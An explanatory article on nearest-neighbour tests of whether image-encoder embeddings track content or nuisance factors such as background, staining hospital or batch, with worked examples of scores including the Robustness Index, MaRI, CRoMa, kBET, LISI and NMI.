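# Nearest-neighbour tests of whether image embeddings follow content or domain, style and background

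## Embeddings, neighbours and the properties that should not matter

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Image search, duplicate removal and many classifiers compare embeddings and treat two pictures as similar if their embeddings are close together. This closeness does not show in what respect the pictures are similar. Searching a large collection for the pictures closest to a photograph of a cow on a beach may return cows, mostly in fields, or beaches, mostly empty. A nearest-neighbour test repeats such searches over many photographs and counts each kind of result to find out whether closeness follows a picture's content or something the user would rather ignore, such as the background.

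The example of the cow on the beach comes from work on classifiers. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The usual explanation, given in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is that most cows in training photographs stand on grassland, so a network can score well by detecting grass. A neighbour test examines the embedding itself, before anyone has trained a classifier on it.

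### From a picture to a list of neighbours

Many current encoders are vision transformers. They cut the image into small square patches, turn each patch into a vector, mix information between the vectors over many layers, and produce one vector that summarises the whole image. The six encoders that Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) compared in *Substance or Style* represent each image as a vector of 768 to 1,376 numbers. In a neighbour test the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, so the distances reflect the encoder as it was before the test.

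The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. Most software first scales every embedding to length 1. The cosine similarity is then simply u · v, and the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cos(u, v)), so both measures put the neighbours in the same order.

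To list the nearest neighbours of the picture under examination (the anchor), the tester embeds every picture in a collection, computes each one's similarity to the anchor, sorts from highest to lowest and keeps the first k. If the anchor belongs to the collection, it ranks first because every picture is its own nearest neighbour, as in the galleries of five neighbours in *Beyond Scalar Distances* (2026). *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), a paper on self-supervised training, avoids this by taking anchors from ImageNet's validation images and neighbours from its 1.28 million training images. Several of the eight nearest neighbours it shows for a baseline encoder share the anchor's colour or background but belong to another class.

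The list of neighbours always has k entries, however distant the last one is, and it depends on the collection as well as the encoder. If a photograph shows a cow on a beach and the collection has no other such picture, every neighbour must differ from it in animal or setting. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single query whose results change with the mix of images in the collection.

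An invented embedding with three entries, for cow, sand and grass, shows how weighting can change an image's nearest neighbour. If the background entries are twice as large as the animal entry, a cow on a beach is (1, 2, 0), a cow in a pasture is (1, 0, 2) and an empty beach is (0, 2, 0). The cow on the beach then has a cosine similarity of 0.20 to the other cow and 0.89 to the empty beach. If the animal entry is twice as large instead, the vectors become (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The similarities are then 0.80 and 0.45, so the other cow is the nearest neighbour. Both versions contain the same information about the three pictures. The entries of real embeddings are not labelled, so testers have to infer the weighting from the neighbours.

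### What each kind of encoder learns to bring together

Ramos and colleagues sort 47 encoders into supervised, self-supervised and image-text families. The families differ in which pictures their training pushes together, and so in which differences between pictures an encoder can ignore without doing worse in training.

Supervised encoders learn to predict a label that a person assigned, usually one of the thousand ImageNet classes. Training rewards them for giving all pictures of a class the same answer, so they can discard differences that do not help to tell the classes apart. They can discard background only to the extent that it does not help predict the class, and background is a fairly good predictor of some classes, such as cows.

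Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Meta that is used throughout this field. A student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same photograph, and each turns its crop into probabilities over learned prototypes. The loss, −Σ p_t log p_s, is small when the student's probabilities p_s match the teacher's p_t. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A second loss term trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and a third spreads apart the embeddings in a batch.

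This kind of training encourages the encoder to ignore the position and size of the crop. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that it also pushes the encoder to discard accidental details such as background and lighting. The argument looks weak for background, because two crops of a photograph of a cow on a beach will usually both contain sand, and matching the crops by their sand lowers the loss just as matching them by the cow does.

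In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) extend the same recipe to a network of 7 billion parameters and derive a range of smaller ones from it. DINOv3's training set contains 1.689 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images. The main technical addition, Gram anchoring, stops the similarities between patches within a picture from degrading over long training. This matters more for maps of parts than for whole-image neighbours.

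Masked autoencoders (MAE) also learn without labels, but they do so by filling in the missing pixels of a picture after much of it has been hidden. No term in the loss compares one photograph with another, so nothing in training makes the distance between two embeddings meaningful. Oquab and colleagues remark that MAE features need supervised fine-tuning, while DINOv2 features work without it. Retrieval results in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) support this. The study searched for everyday objects by the embeddings of their image regions, giving the encoder the whole photograph. The top result had the right category for 88.2% of queries with the DINOv2 model tested and for 24.1% with MAE.

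Image-text encoders learn from captions. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each picture lands near its own caption and away from the captions of other pictures. SigLIP uses the same pairing with a different loss. Siméoni and colleagues report that its successor, SigLIP 2, was trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Pictures with similar captions end up close together, and the encoder can discard whatever captions leave out. It is hard to guess in advance what that will be. "Cow on a beach" names the background and "pencil sketch of a cow" names the style, so training on such captions rewards an encoder for keeping both.

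The published encoders differ in data and size as well as in objective, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a CLIP and a DINO (the forerunner of DINOv2) on the same 10 million pictures with the same architecture. A linear classifier on the frozen embeddings reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy for both, 65.8% and 66.4%. They also looked for pairs of pictures whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that only CLIP placed close tended to share a type of object or written text, while those that only DINO placed close tended to share colours and style. These pairs are the extremes of disagreement between two small-scale models, so the same contrast may not hold for every pair of neighbours that DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 return.

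Training a network to ignore a property does not guarantee that its embeddings will. SimCLR, another self-supervised method, trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of a picture, including blurred ones. Rashtchian and colleagues found its embeddings fairly insensitive to changes of hue, saturation and brightness, but still sensitive to blur. Testers can use the training objective to predict how embeddings will behave, but they still need to measure the distances.

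### Semantic labels and nuisance factors

The semantic label is the property the tester wants similarity to track, such as the species of an animal or the type of a tissue. A nuisance factor is a property the tester wants similarity to ignore, such as background, drawing style, camera or hospital. Saleknia and Sabokrou write an image as a pair (S, N), where S is the semantic signal and N is the nuisance component, and define the ideal comparison as one that uses only S. The task determines which properties of an image belong to S and which to N.

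A bird classifier should ignore the reeds behind a heron, while a scene classifier should use the reeds and ignore the heron. The same encoder may have to serve both. Saleknia and Sabokrou clustered embeddings from one small DINOv2 model on several standard image collections, without using labels to form the clusters. The clusters matched scene categories for about 70% of pictures in a collection of indoor scenes, and object categories for about 82% in a collection of animals and vehicles. Encoding information that one task should ignore is not a defect if another task needs it. Rashtchian and colleagues point out that the same holds for image editing, since a filter for forbidden content should ignore recolouring and overlays, but a detector of attempts to evade that filter depends on them.

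Background can be informative even when it is called a nuisance. Water behind a bird, for example, is decent evidence that the bird is a duck. Meivar and Avidan grant that context helps to identify an object, but they describe problems when the context changes. Beery and colleagues measured this effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Their classifier misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures from locations it had trained on, and in 41% from new locations in the same region. A biologist who plans to move the cameras therefore has good reason to treat background as a nuisance, even though it might be a welcome help at the original locations.

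A test also needs images that break the usual pairing of the two labels. If a cow in a pasture has other cows in pastures as its neighbours, the encoder could be following either the animal or the grass. A cow on a beach helps separate these explanations, because we can check whether its neighbours are cows in pastures or beaches without cows.

### Naming the dataset

Researchers worried that images carry a signature of their source before these encoders existed. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Different subject matter could explain some of that, so they repeated the test on cropped images of cars from five datasets and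 still got 61%, against 20% for guessing. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on YFCC, CC and DataComp, three huge web datasets intended to be diverse. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of unseen images, compared with 33.3% for guessing and an average of 45.4% for twenty machine-learning researchers. A linear classifier using features from a frozen MAE encoder, which had never been trained on those datasets, reached 76.2%.

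Researchers disagree about what the networks pick up. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, repeated the game with only part of the information in each picture. Accuracy was 63.8% with a machine-written one-sentence caption in place of the image, and 48.5% with only the average colour. They concluded that the collections differ substantially in what they show. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the networks' accuracy to resolution, the height and width of a picture in pixels. The collections hold pictures of different original resolutions, and resizing them all to one format leaves faint traces of the original. In their test, networks trained on the game assigned 75% to 83% of meaningless 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where pictures of that size are common. This shows that resolution alone can drive the answer, but it does not explain the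 accuracy on captions, which contain no pixels. It seems likely that content and traces of resizing both contribute.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried the game on frozen DINOv2 embeddings. A linear classifier trained to identify the source collection reached 66.9% accuracy. When they instead grouped the embeddings into three clusters and matched clusters to collections to maximise accuracy, the result was 47.0%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They take the lower number as the better measure of real difference in content. That reading assumes that DINOv2 groups pictures by content, which is what a neighbour test is meant to check. The two results do show that a classifier can recover a property from embeddings that do not cluster closely by that property. Researchers who call a nuisance factor "entangled" with content may mean any of three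 things.

- **The factor is decodable.** A classifier trained on the embeddings can recover it for new pictures. Decodability is common: Rashtchian and colleagues trained small networks to tell 30 kinds of image alteration from one another and from the untouched original, and exceeded 93% accuracy with all six encoders.
- **The factor dominates distance.** Pictures that share the nuisance value and differ in content lie closer together than pictures that share the content and differ in the nuisance value. The empty beach beats the cow in the pasture.
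- **The factor is inseparable from content.** No later processing of the embedding can remove it without losing the content as well.

The invented embedding of cow, sand and grass shows how these claims differ. Sand is decodable under both weightings because it has its own entry, and separable under both because deleting the sand and grass entries leaves the cow entry intact. It dominates distance under only one weighting. Sand would be inseparable from cow if the embedding were a single number that rose by one for a cow and by one for sand. A cow in a pasture and an empty beach would then both score 1, and no later processing could tell them apart. Actual encoders have hundreds of entries, which leaves room to record properties separately, and Rashtchian and colleagues found that one small network on top of a frozen embedding could name both the object and the alteration well.

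A neighbour test directly addresses which property dominates distance, because it ranks images by distance. It does not settle either of the other claims. A classifier trained on the same embeddings may still find the cow when a photo of a cow on a beach retrieves empty beaches, or use the beach when the photo retrieves cows.

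## Scoring a neighbourhood with two sets of labels

Scoring a list of neighbours requires two labels for every picture, one for its content and one for the nuisance factor. The tester then counts how many neighbours share each of the anchor's labels. Several of the scores come from digital pathology, where encoders embed small square tiles cut from scans of stained tissue. There, the content label is a type of tissue or cancer, and the nuisance label is the hospital, because hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently. The same counting works for photographs labelled by animal, such as a cow, and by background, such as a beach.

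### From pictures to typed neighbours

For this test, every semantic label should occur with every nuisance value, in equal numbers if possible. The Camelyon benchmark of lymph-node tissue, as used in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026), has 5,100 tiles for each combination of tissue (tumour or normal) and hospital (one of two), or 20,400 in total. Archives do not always have images for every combination. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) covers five cancer types and five medical centres, with data for 20 of the 25 combinations, and uses ten slides per combination and ten tiles per slide.

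The tester then embeds every picture with the frozen encoder and scales each embedding to length 1.

Before ranking, the tester removes near-duplicates and, for each anchor, every picture from the same physical source. Grisi and colleagues exclude all tiles from the anchor's own slide. These tiles resemble each other because they show the same piece of tissue, and they always share a hospital, so keeping them would overstate the hospital's influence between slides. For wildlife photographs, the tester would exclude frames from the same burst as the anchor. Yoo (2026) took the same precaution with text in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, merging the preprint and published versions of the same work before auditing embeddings of scientific papers.

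The tester lists the anchor's k nearest neighbours among the remaining pictures and sorts them into four types: SS, SO, OS and OO. The first letter shows whether the neighbour's semantic label is the same as the anchor's (S) or other (O), and the second letter shows this for the nuisance value.

| Type | Semantic label | Nuisance value | Example when the anchor is a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
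| SS | same | same | another cow on a beach |
| SO (cross-nuisance match) | same | other | a cow in a pasture |
| OS (same-nuisance distractor) | other | same | a dog on a beach |
| OO | other | other | a dog in a pasture |

An encoder that followed only the animal would list SS and SO neighbours, while one that followed only the background would list SS and OS neighbours. An SS neighbour therefore fits either influence, and an OO neighbour fits neither. Only comparing the number of SO and OS neighbours shows which influence is stronger.

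SS neighbours give some evidence of whether the nuisance factor affects distance at all. In Camelyon, an anchor has about as many tiles of the same tissue type from the other hospital as from its own, so an encoder unaffected by the hospital would return SS and SO neighbours about equally often. In the lists that Grisi and colleagues scored, 86% to 93% of neighbours were SS. The hospital therefore does affect distance, but this count cannot show whether it has a larger effect than tissue type.

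### The share expected by chance

Suppose 50% of the pictures in a collection show pastures, 30% beaches and 20% snow. The anchor is a cow on a beach, and its ten nearest neighbours are 4 SS, 2 SO, 3 OS and 1 OO. Seven of the ten (4 SS and 3 OS) have the same background as the anchor. To interpret that proportion, the tester needs to know what proportion an encoder with no information about backgrounds would produce.

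A randomly chosen anchor belongs to a group with share p with probability p, and a randomly chosen neighbour comes from the same group with probability p again. The chance that both come from that group is p². Adding up the groups gives the chance level for the whole collection:

chance = Σ p² = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

For beach anchors alone, the chance level is 0.3, the share of beaches. A tester who scores only some groups should therefore average the chance levels of those groups.

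Yoo uses this sum as a baseline and divides the observed rate by it to get an enrichment. The rate and the enrichment can rank fields differently, and both are hard to interpret without the baseline. For physics papers, 68.1% of the neighbours under Google's Gemini embeddings came from the anchor's sub-field, 26 times the chance level of 2.63%. For biomedical papers the rate was only 31.8%, but this was 198 times the chance level of 0.161%, which is low because biomedicine divides into many smaller sub-fields.

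The chance level is also valid only if the two labels are unrelated. For example, a dataset might contain 100 cows, 90 on grass and 10 on sand, and 100 camels, 90 on sand and 10 on grass. Half the pictures show each background, so the chance level is 0.5. But an encoder that ignored the background and returned random animals of the right species would still match the anchor's background with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A tester who compared 0.82 with 0.5 would mistake an effect of species for an effect of background. Using equal numbers of pictures for each combination of species and background, or comparing only pictures with the same semantic label, prevents this mistake.

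### Why groups of unequal size mislead

Unequal group sizes also bias a test that compares the nearest members of two groups, because the larger group has more candidates and is therefore likely to contain the closer picture. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) worked out this effect for medical images, where most patients do not have the finding the doctor is looking for.

CANDOR takes an image with a finding, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and computes its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours with the finding and to its five nearest neighbours without it. The image is discordant if the second average is higher. The discordance rate is the share of images with the finding that are discordant. For chest X-rays, all candidate neighbours come from the same site and show the same view as the original image, so CANDOR compares SS neighbours with OS neighbours.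 It therefore measures whether an encoder separates images with a finding from images without it when the recorded acquisition conditions are equal. It does not measure whether the hospital affects similarity more than the finding does.

Suppose that 5 candidates in 100 have the finding and that the embeddings carry no information about it. To simplify the calculation, suppose also that each group has one neighbour instead of five. Each candidate is equally likely to be the closest, so the closest lacks the finding 95% of the time and the discordance rate is 0.95. This rate reflects only how rare the finding is, although it makes the encoder look terrible at recognising it.

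Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues correct this by drawing the same number of candidates from each group, up to 4,000, so that the two reference banks are equally likely to contain the closest image. If the embeddings carry no information about the label, swapping the banks leaves the distribution of similarities unchanged but reverses the sign of the difference between the two averages. A positive difference is therefore as likely as a negative one, so the chance level is 1/2, apart from ties. An anchor that belongs to one of the banks is removed from it, which leaves that bank one image short. With five neighbours and banks of 4,000, this raises the chance level to at most 0.501.

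They tested the correction by shuffling the labels within each site and view, which gave a median discordance rate of 0.996 with all images as candidates and 0.498 with equal banks. With the true labels, eleven encoders had rates of 0.732 to 0.927 on chest X-rays when the banks were unequal, and 0.277 to 0.463 when they were equal. All the encoders therefore seem worse than chance with unequal banks and better than chance with equal ones. Unequal groups distorted the encoders' scores more than their order, which had a rank correlation of 0.891 between the two versions.

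Making the banks equal in size discards data, but this appears to have only a modest effect on the results. Redrawing the banks ten times changed an encoder's rate by at most 0.014. The banks could also contain other images of the anchor's own patient, and excluding these changed the rate by at most 0.041.

Embeddings can contain the information even when the rate is 1/2. For glaucoma, the median rate over ten encoders was 0.500, so the disease had little influence on which images were closest. But for the trained encoders, linear classifiers fitted to the same embeddings ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one 64% to 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

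### The two versions of the Robustness Index

De Jong and colleagues proposed the Robustness Index to compare the influence of biology with that of the medical centre. They count the neighbours that share the anchor's biological class, count those that share its medical centre, add up each count over all anchors, and divide the first total by the second. In terms of the four types,

R = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS).

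The index was computed from the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. It exceeds 1 when more neighbours share the image's class than share its centre. The cow on the beach has 4 SS, 2 SO, 3 OS and 1 OO neighbours, so its index is (4 + 2)/(4 + 3) = 6/7 = 0.86.

SS neighbours count in both the numerator and the denominator, so they pull the ratio towards 1. If the list had 40 SS neighbours instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, the ratio would be 42/43 = 0.98. Two encoders with the same balance of SO and OS neighbours can score differently because one returns more SS neighbours.

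The upper end of the scale is also lower than the paper suggests. De Jong and colleagues write that the index tends to infinity for an encoder that ignores the centre and is organised entirely by biology, but such an encoder would still return some images from the anchor's centre by chance. In their own dataset, with 20 combinations of equal size, an encoder that perfectly followed cancer type and ignored the centre would draw about a quarter of its neighbours from the anchor's centre and score about 4. To approach infinity, an encoder would have to push images from the same centre apart, which is a form of sensitivity to the centre. An encoder with no information about either label would score about 1 on the same data, because the chance levels for class and centre are both 0.21, so a score of 1 can mean either that two strong influences balance or that neither is present.

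Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, adopted a different formula under the same name for PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). As Grisi and colleagues give the definition, the PathoROB index drops the SS and OO neighbours and takes

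RI = SO / (SO + OS),

with both counts added up over all anchors before the division. It runs from 0, where every informative neighbour is a distractor, to 1, where every one is a match. The worked neighbourhood gives 2/5 = 0.40. A reader has to check which version a paper uses, since 0.86 and 0.40 describe the same ten neighbours. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, for example, compared their own measure with the original ratio.

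A PathoROB index of 0.5 is neutral only if anchors have equally many SO and OS candidates. They do in Camelyon, and in a PathoROB dataset with four cancer types from four centres. Another of its datasets, Tolkach-ESCA, has six types of oesophageal tissue from three centres, with 500 tiles in each combination. An anchor there has 1,000 possible SO neighbours from the two other centres and up to 2,500 possible OS neighbours from the five other tissue types. Randomly chosen neighbours would give a score of about 1,000/3,500 = 0.29, so an encoder scoring 0.45 would be above chance on that dataset but below it on Camelyon. The equal banks of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues would also solve this if the tester drew as many SO as OS candidates for each anchor, a step the PathoROB formula does not include.

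Adding up the counts before dividing also gives more weight to anchors with more SO or OS neighbours. If ten anchors have one SO neighbour each and one anchor has ten OS neighbours, the index is 0.5, although ten of the eleven anchors favour content.

### Adding distance to the counts

Counts do not reflect how far away the neighbours are. Suppose both SO neighbours in the worked list lie at a cosine distance of 0.30 from the anchor, and all three OS neighbours at 0.20. The PathoROB index would be 0.40, and it would still be 0.40 if the two distances were swapped.

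Grisi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, the Margin-aware Robustness Index (MaRI), keeps the PathoROB formula but weights each SO or OS neighbour by exp(−d/τ), where d is its distance from the anchor. The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and they set it to the median distance of each encoder's SO and OS neighbours. With τ = 0.20, each SO neighbour in the worked list has a weight of 0.223 and each OS neighbour a weight of 0.368. MaRI is therefore 0.446/(0.446 + 1.104) = 0.29, lower than the unweighted score because the OS neighbours are closer to the anchor.

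Weighting made little difference on real encoders. On Camelyon, MaRI stayed within 0.07 of the PathoROB index for every pathology encoder. Grisi and colleagues attribute this partly to how few lists contain both SO and OS neighbours (a median of 4.6% of the lists that counted), and they write that the two scores can differ only in such lists. But their formula adds up the weights of all anchors before dividing, so the scores can also differ when no list contains both. If one anchor has a single SO neighbour at distance 0.30 and another has a single OS neighbour at distance 0.20, the count gives 0.50 and the weighted version 0.38. The scores more likely agree because the neighbours in a short list all lie at similar distances and so have similar weights.

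The second remedy gives up the fixed list. For each anchor, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) finds the m nearest SO neighbours and the m nearest OS neighbours, however far down the ranking they are. It averages the distances within each type and computes

CRoMa = (dOS − dSO) / (dOS + dSO).

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when pictures with the same content but a different nuisance value are closer to the anchor than the distractors are. The worked anchor, with m = 2, has a margin of (0.20 − 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30) = −0.2. Grisi and colleagues use m = 5, which here would require looking beyond the tenth neighbour. The choice of m hardly affected the ranking of encoders, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 between m = 1 and m = 20 on each of three benchmarks.

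Dividing by the sum of the distances makes the margin depend only on the ratio of the two average distances, not on their overall scale, which differs greatly between encoders. A margin of 0.7 means that the distractors are on average about 5.7 times as far away as the matches.

| Score | Calculation for the worked neighbourhood | Result | Value for an encoder with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
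| Share with the anchor's background | (4 + 3)/10 | 0.70 | 0.38 over all anchors, 0.30 for beach anchors |
| Original Robustness Index | (4 + 2)/(4 + 3) | 0.86 | 1 if both labels have the same chance level |
| PathoROB index | 2/(2 + 3) | 0.40 | 0.5 with equal numbers of SO and OS candidates |
| MaRI (τ = 0.20) | 0.446/(0.446 + 1.104) | 0.29 | 0.5 with equal numbers of SO and OS candidates |
| CRoMa (m = 2) | (0.20 − 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30) | −0.20 | about 0 with equal numbers of SO and OS candidates |

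Each anchor has its own margin, so the tester can look at the whole distribution. Grisi and colleagues report the median, the share of images with a margin of zero or less, and the average of the lowest tenth. On Camelyon, two encoders had the same median of 0.20, but 12.9% of images had margins at or below zero for one and 22.5% for the other, a difference that a single pooled score would have hidden.

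Unequal group sizes still affect CRoMa. On Tolkach-ESCA, it searches for the nearest OS neighbours among up to 2,500 candidates and the nearest SO neighbours among 1,000, so an encoder with no information would tend to have a negative margin. For ranking encoders, CRoMa also adds little to a much simpler test, a k-NN probe that gives each tile the majority label of its neighbours. Grisi and colleagues used this probe to predict each tile's hospital, and on Camelyon its accuracy put the encoders in nearly the reverse order of their median margins (rank correlation −0.94). They conclude that CRoMa's main advantage is that it scores each image separately, which seems right.

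### Choosing k and losing images

An index with a fixed k needs a rule for choosing k. De Jong and colleagues simply used 50. The PathoROB procedure, as Grisi and colleagues describe it, tests values from 1 to 91 for each encoder and selects the one at which a k-NN probe best predicts the biological class. It then uses the median of the selected values for all encoders.

On Camelyon this rule gives k = 11, which excludes most images from the score. An anchor contributes to the PathoROB index or to MaRI only if its list contains at least one SO or OS neighbour, and only 10% to 46% of images met this condition, depending on the encoder. The median rank of the first SO or OS neighbour was about 149.

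Choosing k for accuracy causes much of this loss. The k-NN probe is most accurate when nearly all the neighbours have the right label, and the easiest such neighbours to find are SS neighbours from the same hospital. The rule therefore favours short lists of SS neighbours, which the index discards. The remaining images also differ between encoders. One encoder's score was based on about 2,000 of the 20,400 tiles and another's on about 9,400, so a difference in score could come from the choice of images as well as from the embeddings.

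Longer lists let more images count towards the score. On the dataset with four cancer types and four centres, the same rule gives k = 71, and at least 99% of images counted for every pathology encoder. But a longer list covers a wider region, so the score reflects the closest images less. If k grew to the size of the collection, every encoder would return the same list and get the same score. De Jong and colleagues also plotted, for every rank, the share of neighbours with the anchor's cancer type and the share with its centre. Such a plot shows whether a conclusion depends on k. In their data, both shares kept falling even among the most distant images, so both labels shaped the whole embedding space.

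CRoMa scores every image as long as the collection contains m neighbours of each type, but some of those neighbours are far down the ranking. For Hibou-L, one of the pathology encoders, the nearest SO tile had a median rank of 9,089 and the nearest OS tile 327. Someone who searches with this encoder and looks at the first ten results would usually see neither. A fixed-k score is closer to what that person sees, while CRoMa describes the order of images further down. It makes sense to report both, along with the share of images that the fixed-k score covers.

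### Older mixing scores from single-cell genomics

Biologists who measure the gene activity of individual cells have a similar problem, because cells that a laboratory processes in one batch can resemble each other for technical reasons. Two scores from this field, kBET and LISI, measure how well batches mix among a cell's nearest neighbours.

The k-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test (kBET) compares the batch labels in a neighbourhood with those in the whole dataset. *Sampling time-dependent artifacts in single-cell genomics studies* describes the comparison as a Pearson chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the batches. For the worked neighbourhood, with backgrounds in place of batches, the expected counts among ten neighbours are 5 pastures, 3 beaches and 2 snow scenes. If the actual counts are 2, 7 and 1, the sum is 9/5 + 16/3 + 1/2 = 7.6. This exceeds 5.99,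 the usual 5% threshold for three groups, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the backgrounds are well mixed, although the threshold is only approximate with so few neighbours. The kBET score is the share of neighbourhoods in which the test rejects that hypothesis. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* runs kBET on a random 10% of cells and interprets a share near zero as good mixing.

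kBET can go wrong in the same way as the cows and camels. If one batch contains more of a certain cell type, neighbours of that type will come mostly from that batch even if there is no technical effect. *Systems spatiotemporal dynamics of traumatic brain injury at single-cell resolution reveals humanin* notes that Büttner and colleagues, who developed kBET, saw worse results on whole datasets for this reason, and it applies the test to each cell type separately. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* does the same, and sets k to the median number of cells per batch within the type, with limits of 10 and 100. Applied within a type, kBET compares SS with SO neighbours. It can detect that the batch affects distance, but not whether the batch outweighs the cell type.

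The Local Inverse Simpson's Index (LISI) turns the shares q of the groups in a neighbourhood into an effective number of groups:

LISI = 1 / Σ q².

The same sum of squared shares gives the chance level when it is calculated over the whole collection instead of a neighbourhood. A neighbourhood with only one group scores 1, and one with two equal groups scores 2. The worked neighbourhood, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, scores 1/0.54 = 1.85 if every neighbour counts equally. In practice, LISI gives closer neighbours more weight in the shares. *FedscGen*, a paper on correcting batch effects, computes LISI once for batches, where a high value indicates good mixing, and once for cell types, where a value near 1 indicates that the types are well separated. It treats a batch value close to the number of batches as ideal, but this is attainable only if the batches are equally large. With three batches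 in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, perfectly mixed neighbourhoods score 1/0.38 = 2.63, not 3.

LISI does not use the anchor's own label, so a beach surrounded entirely by pastures scores 1, the same as a beach surrounded entirely by beaches. Separate values for batches and cell types also do not show how the two labels combine in individual neighbours, so they cannot replace a count of SO and OS. kBET counts labels and ignores how far away each neighbour is. The Cell Mix Score, a later related method, compares the distributions of distances to neighbours from each batch, according to *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*.

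### Pictures that appear in too many lists

Neighbour lists are not independent evidence, because the same picture can appear in many of them. In data with many dimensions, a few pictures, called hubs, often appear in a great many lists while most appear in few or none. This tendency is called hubness. A picture slightly closer than average to the centre of the collection is also slightly closer to almost every other picture, and when all distances are similar, that small difference is enough to put it in many lists.

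To measure hubness, the tester counts how many neighbour lists each picture appears in. If each of n pictures serves as an anchor with k neighbours, the lists have n × k places in total, so the average count is always k. A wider spread of counts means stronger hubness. With 1,000 pictures and k = 10, a picture that appears in 400 lists fills 4% of all places.

A single picture can shift a score if it is a hub. Suppose a hazy photograph of an empty beach is close to nearly everything. It is an OS neighbour for every animal on a beach, so it lowers the PathoROB index each time. For animals in pastures it is an OO neighbour, which the index ignores, so nothing offsets the loss. The tester might conclude that the encoder generally favours background when this one photograph is responsible. CRoMa is also vulnerable. It averages over five neighbours, which limits the photograph's share of the average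 for any one anchor to a fifth, but the photograph can be among the five for hundreds of anchors.

The formulas for the Robustness Index, MaRI and CRoMa contain no correction for hubs. The simplest check is to look at the pictures with the highest counts and recompute the score without them. Another is to draw new reference banks, since each draw leaves out different pictures. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues saw small changes over ten draws, which is indirect evidence that a few hubs did not determine their results. Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding before scaling often reduces hubness, but it also changes the distances, so the score no longer describes the encoder's original embeddings.

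## Clusters and two-dimensional maps

Each neighbour score describes the surroundings of one anchor image. These scores can show that a cow on a beach usually has other beach pictures nearby, but not whether the whole collection divides into beaches and pastures or into cows and dogs. To find out, a tester can cluster the embeddings, dividing them into groups without using labels, and compare the groups with the semantic and nuisance labels.

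The most common clustering method, k-means, starts with K points in the embedding space, where K is a number the tester chooses. It assigns each picture to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the pictures assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

### Comparing clusters with two sets of labels

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a picture's cluster reveals about its label. It relies on entropy, H, the uncertainty about a label in bits: 1 bit for two equally common labels, 2 bits for four. The mutual information I(U,V) is the average number of bits by which knowing the cluster U reduces the uncertainty about the label V. Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, use the formula

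NMI(U,V) = 2 · I(U,V) / (H(U) + H(V)).

The result is 0 if the clusters reveal nothing about the labels and 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one label.

Suppose a collection has 25 pictures of each combination of cow or dog with beach or pasture, and k-means with K = 2 returns two clusters of 50, one of which holds 40 of the 50 beach pictures and 30 of the 50 cows. Someone who knows a picture's cluster can guess its background correctly 80% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. Background and cluster each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits and the NMI for background is also 0.28. The cluster gives the right animal only 60% of the time, and the NMI for animal is 0.03. NMI is therefore not the percentage of pictures guessed correctly, but the higher value for background shows that these clusters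 follow background more than animal.

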